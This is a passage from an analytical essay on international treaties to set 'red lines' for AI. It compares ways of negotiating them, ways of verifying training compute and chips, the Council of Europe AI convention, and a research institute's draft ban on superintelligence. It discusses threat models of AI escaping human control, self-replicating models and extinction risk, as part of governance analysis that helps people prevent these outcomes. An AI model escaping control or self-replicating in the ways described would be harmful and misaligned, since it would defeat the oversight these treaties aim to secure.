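| General Assembly resolution | Half the states voting, or just over a third if the Assembly treats the question as important | A treaty is possible but would not bind them | Nuclear weapons ban: 9 months; High Seas Treaty: nearly 6 years |
| Ministerial statement | Nobody outside the group | The same, though members could use their markets and chip suppliers as leverage | Landmines: 14 months; cluster munitions: 21 months |
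| Framework convention, then protocols | Any participant under a consensus rule; otherwise a large minority | The framework would work, but protocols on frontier AI would achieve little | Ozone: 30 months from convention to protocol |

The ministerial route looks best for prohibitions on uses, because a government that bans social scoring protects its own people regardless of who else signs. For prohibitions on what frontier models can do, it would probably be better for the United States and China to negotiate a treaty themselves and then open it to other countries, as the nuclear powers did with the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

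### A list, verification and an independent body

The campaign wants any treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation.

The list would require each government to ban the conduct for everyone in its jurisdiction. The organisers argue that common rules would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker ones. That works only if the national laws match, so the treaty would have to specify what those laws must cover and perhaps the minimum penalties.

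The methods inspectors could use to verify compliance depend on the prohibition. For a limit on training, they can count chips and check how they are being used. For a behaviour such as self-replication, they have to test models, including ones that companies use internally. For a government's own conduct, such as connecting AI to nuclear launch systems, they may have no acceptable method.

The campaign's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, the agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. It can do this because uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh and lock away. Anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy them to another computer, so an AI agency could track chips much more easily than models.

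The organisers also suggest a role for the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes. These institutes know how to test models, but each belongs to a government that has some reason to be lenient with its own companies. China was not among the network's founding members.

The independent body would decide what to do when inspectors found something suspicious. Its independence would depend on who appoints its head, who pays for it and who can overrule it.

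Segerie's technical body, which would update the definitions, should follow the Montreal Protocol's voting rules rather than require unanimity as the Rotterdam Convention does. If the Protocol's parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds even those who voted against it, without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. A similar rule in an AI treaty would let a majority revise the test for self-replication but not add a ban on mass surveillance.

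Governments might still argue about which changes are merely technical. Lowering a limit on computing power tenfold changes one number, but it could make a company's next model illegal. In the United States, Congress or an agency would probably also have to enact each update, because a federal appeals court held in 2006 that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not enforceable law in American courts.

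### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already taken one AI treaty through most of these steps. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024 after two years of drafting. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as covering AI systems from design to decommissioning. The Council of Europe lists 11 non-members that helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

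The parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and manage risks, offer remedies when these activities violate people's rights, and report to a conference of the parties. Where appropriate, they must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. This requirement resembles the campaign's line on impersonation but leaves more room for exceptions.

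The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For companies, parties can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its existing AI Act.

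The Dutch government's register of the treaty's status, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories but only one ratification in late October 2026. The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has done neither.

Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU, which has ratified, is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three by members. Even if they all came this month, the waiting period described in the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* would delay entry into force until April 2027. The convention demands fairly little, yet more than two years after it opened for signature,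 it still does not bind anyone as a treaty.

The convention is also not a red lines treaty, because it contains no list of forbidden uses or behaviours. It requires each party to *assess the need* for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* overstates this by saying that the convention includes a moratorium on AI incompatible with those rights. The convention also provides for reports rather than inspections.

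In principle, the parties could add red lines to the convention in a protocol. But countries that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. Any party could therefore keep China out, which makes the convention a poor basis for rules that need China's participation.

### A ban that nobody may break even once

The campaign's sequence assumes that non-binding promises will be enough for the few years diplomats need to write a treaty. The best case against this assumption comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the danger of AI escaping human control. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the institute published a full draft of an agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

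They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so whoever builds one first, anywhere, could cause human extinction. They consider even a 10% chance of this unacceptable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single failure. The draft's commentary therefore says that a breakout by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Rivals will not trust each other with stakes this high, so each must be able to check what the other is doing.

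The ban also has to apply well before superintelligence. No developer can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a government that waited for proof of danger might act too late. The draft therefore limits the computing power and research that developers need to make AI more capable:

| Articles | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I–II | No party may develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it |
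| III and XIV | The United States and China form an Executive Council, which can amend the agreement by consensus; a technical body proposes changes to definitions and limits |
| IV | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and advance approval for those above 10²² |
| V–VII | All but the smallest clusters of AI chips go into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor their use; chip production is monitored too |
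| VIII–IX | Bans on research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, with interviews to check compliance |
| X–XI | Asylum for whistleblowers, inspections at 24 hours' notice, and a procedure for disputes |
| XII | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone trying to build superintelligence |
| XIII | Tests of permitted models, to see whether the limits need revising |
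| XV | Unlimited duration; a party may leave with 12 months' notice but must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

The draft's limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. A cluster counts as small only if it has no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the level of computation that requires approval, and two years to reach the forbidden level.

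Delay would make a treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improving algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, on this trend it would need about 11,000 after two years, 1,200 after four and fewer than 100 after six and a half. If negotiations took as long as those on the High Seas Treaty, the data centres that mattered could be very hard to detect by the time states reached agreement.

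This argument is serious, but the draft has its own weaknesses. The Executive Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block Security Council action over biological weapons. The draft partly makes up for this by providing for permanent monitoring of declared sites and letting both countries use their own intelligence. Military strikes are also a doubtful way to enforce an agreement between nuclear powers.

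The draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is out of date, since AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if models became more capable, governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more invasive and might not be possible.

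The draft would phase in verification. Governments would have 120 days after entry into force to find and register their chips. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips could take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to be on site until those are ready.

The disagreement with the campaign is also narrower than it seems. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose, and they sketch a staged path towards it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, who would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels, disclose their data centres confidentially and notify each other of large training runs. Next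 they would test methods of verification, and the ban would take effect only after that.

The United States and China have arguably taken a few of these steps already, with the Lima statement and the incident channel. On the staged path, neither country ever stops developing frontier AI based on trust in the other's word, but there is also no ban in the meantime.

### How the agreement would end

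The two superpowers might also want to know how they could leave an agreement. Finke recommends limiting training for a fixed term of five years. The conditions for raising the limit would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

Finke considers several conditions and finds problems with all of them. Governments might not accept the verdict of a council of experts. A few years without serious accidents would prove little, since the most capable systems would not exist yet, and someone who wanted the limits to last could stage an accident. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it would not show whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race ahead.

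| | Superintelligence draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| After withdrawal | State gives up or disables its large chip clusters | No such requirement |
| Main worry | A state leaves and builds superintelligence | States refuse to join, or break an agreement they cannot leave |

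Finke is more realistic about what governments would sign. A country that withdrew because it thought its supreme interests were in danger would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first, and Scher and colleagues admit that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. But if the estimate of threefold annual progress is right and research continues, a training run at the limit would achieve by the end of a five-year agreement what takes 243 times as much computation today. The limit would therefore slow AI progress but not stop it, and any government that wanted the agreement to end could refuse to extend it.

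Most red lines do not have this problem. A ban on AI helping terrorists to make pathogens can be permanent, because nobody expects such help to become safe. Finke notes that restrictions on specific capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would target the danger directly. But nobody has yet defined those capabilities in a way that developers could not get around. Limits on computing power are easier to define than red lines, but harder to end.

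A red lines treaty could leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Omitting the clause would suit a ban meant to hold under any circumstances, but it would probably deter some governments from joining.

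### Which promises can wait for verification

Suppose two countries promise not to build superintelligence, and each has a 2% chance per year of secretly breaking its promise. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, over three years, and about 22% over six. These risks are far too high if any breach could be fatal, but they would be acceptable for a ban on chatbots that pretend to be human.

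This test is not quite fair, because verification will not be available for some time whatever governments do. The alternative to an unverified promise may be no promise, which could be even more dangerous, since a promise broken 11% of the time is usually better than none.

The exception is a promise that hurts a state if it complies while its rival cheats. If the United States stopped its most advanced AI research and China secretly continued, China would gain the lead by breaking its promise. Both governments would foresee this, so each would have a reason to cheat first. An unverified ban on superintelligence could therefore be worse than no ban, because it would hold back only the more honest side. A ban on social scoring doesn't have this problem, because a country gains nothing by scoring its citizens just because another country does.

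| Prohibition | What one secret breach could do | What a state loses if it complies and a rival cheats | Can it start as an unverified promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Harm the offender's own citizens | Nothing | Yes |
| Impersonation of humans | Help fraudsters, whose victims often notice | Very little | Yes |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Make accidental war more likely | Little, unless it fears a surprise attack on its leaders | Yes, and it may have to remain one |
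| Help with biological weapons | Contribute to a pandemic | Little | Yes, if independent testing starts soon |
| Autonomous weapons | Cause unlawful deaths, mostly in war | Military strength | Yes, but it would probably not last |
| Self-replicating AI | Spread copies that nobody can recall | Some useful AI agents | Only briefly |
| Superintelligence | Possibly kill everyone | Possibly its independence | No |

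Biological weapons are the hardest case for deciding whether to start with a political promise or a treaty. A breach could be catastrophic, but outsiders can test publicly available models without a treaty, so they could partly verify a promise about released models from the start. The main gap is models with downloadable weights, because a developer could not withdraw a dangerous one after publishing it. Governments could reasonably start with a promise, as long as they required testing before publication.

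Scher and colleagues are therefore right about superintelligence, but their argument does not apply to most of the campaign's examples. For those, a few years of unverified promises would be tolerable and probably better than waiting.

Governments could still make useful political agreements on superintelligence before a treaty, provided these covered things that the other side can check. The United States and China could declare their largest data centres, announce big training runs in advance and let each other's inspectors test their methods at a few sites. They could also state that they intend to ban superintelligence, so long as neither stopped its own work merely because the other had promised to. This would put verification before prohibition, the reverse of the campaign's usual order. It also leaves less time than the campaign's approach, because the chips become harder to find each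 year as algorithms improve.
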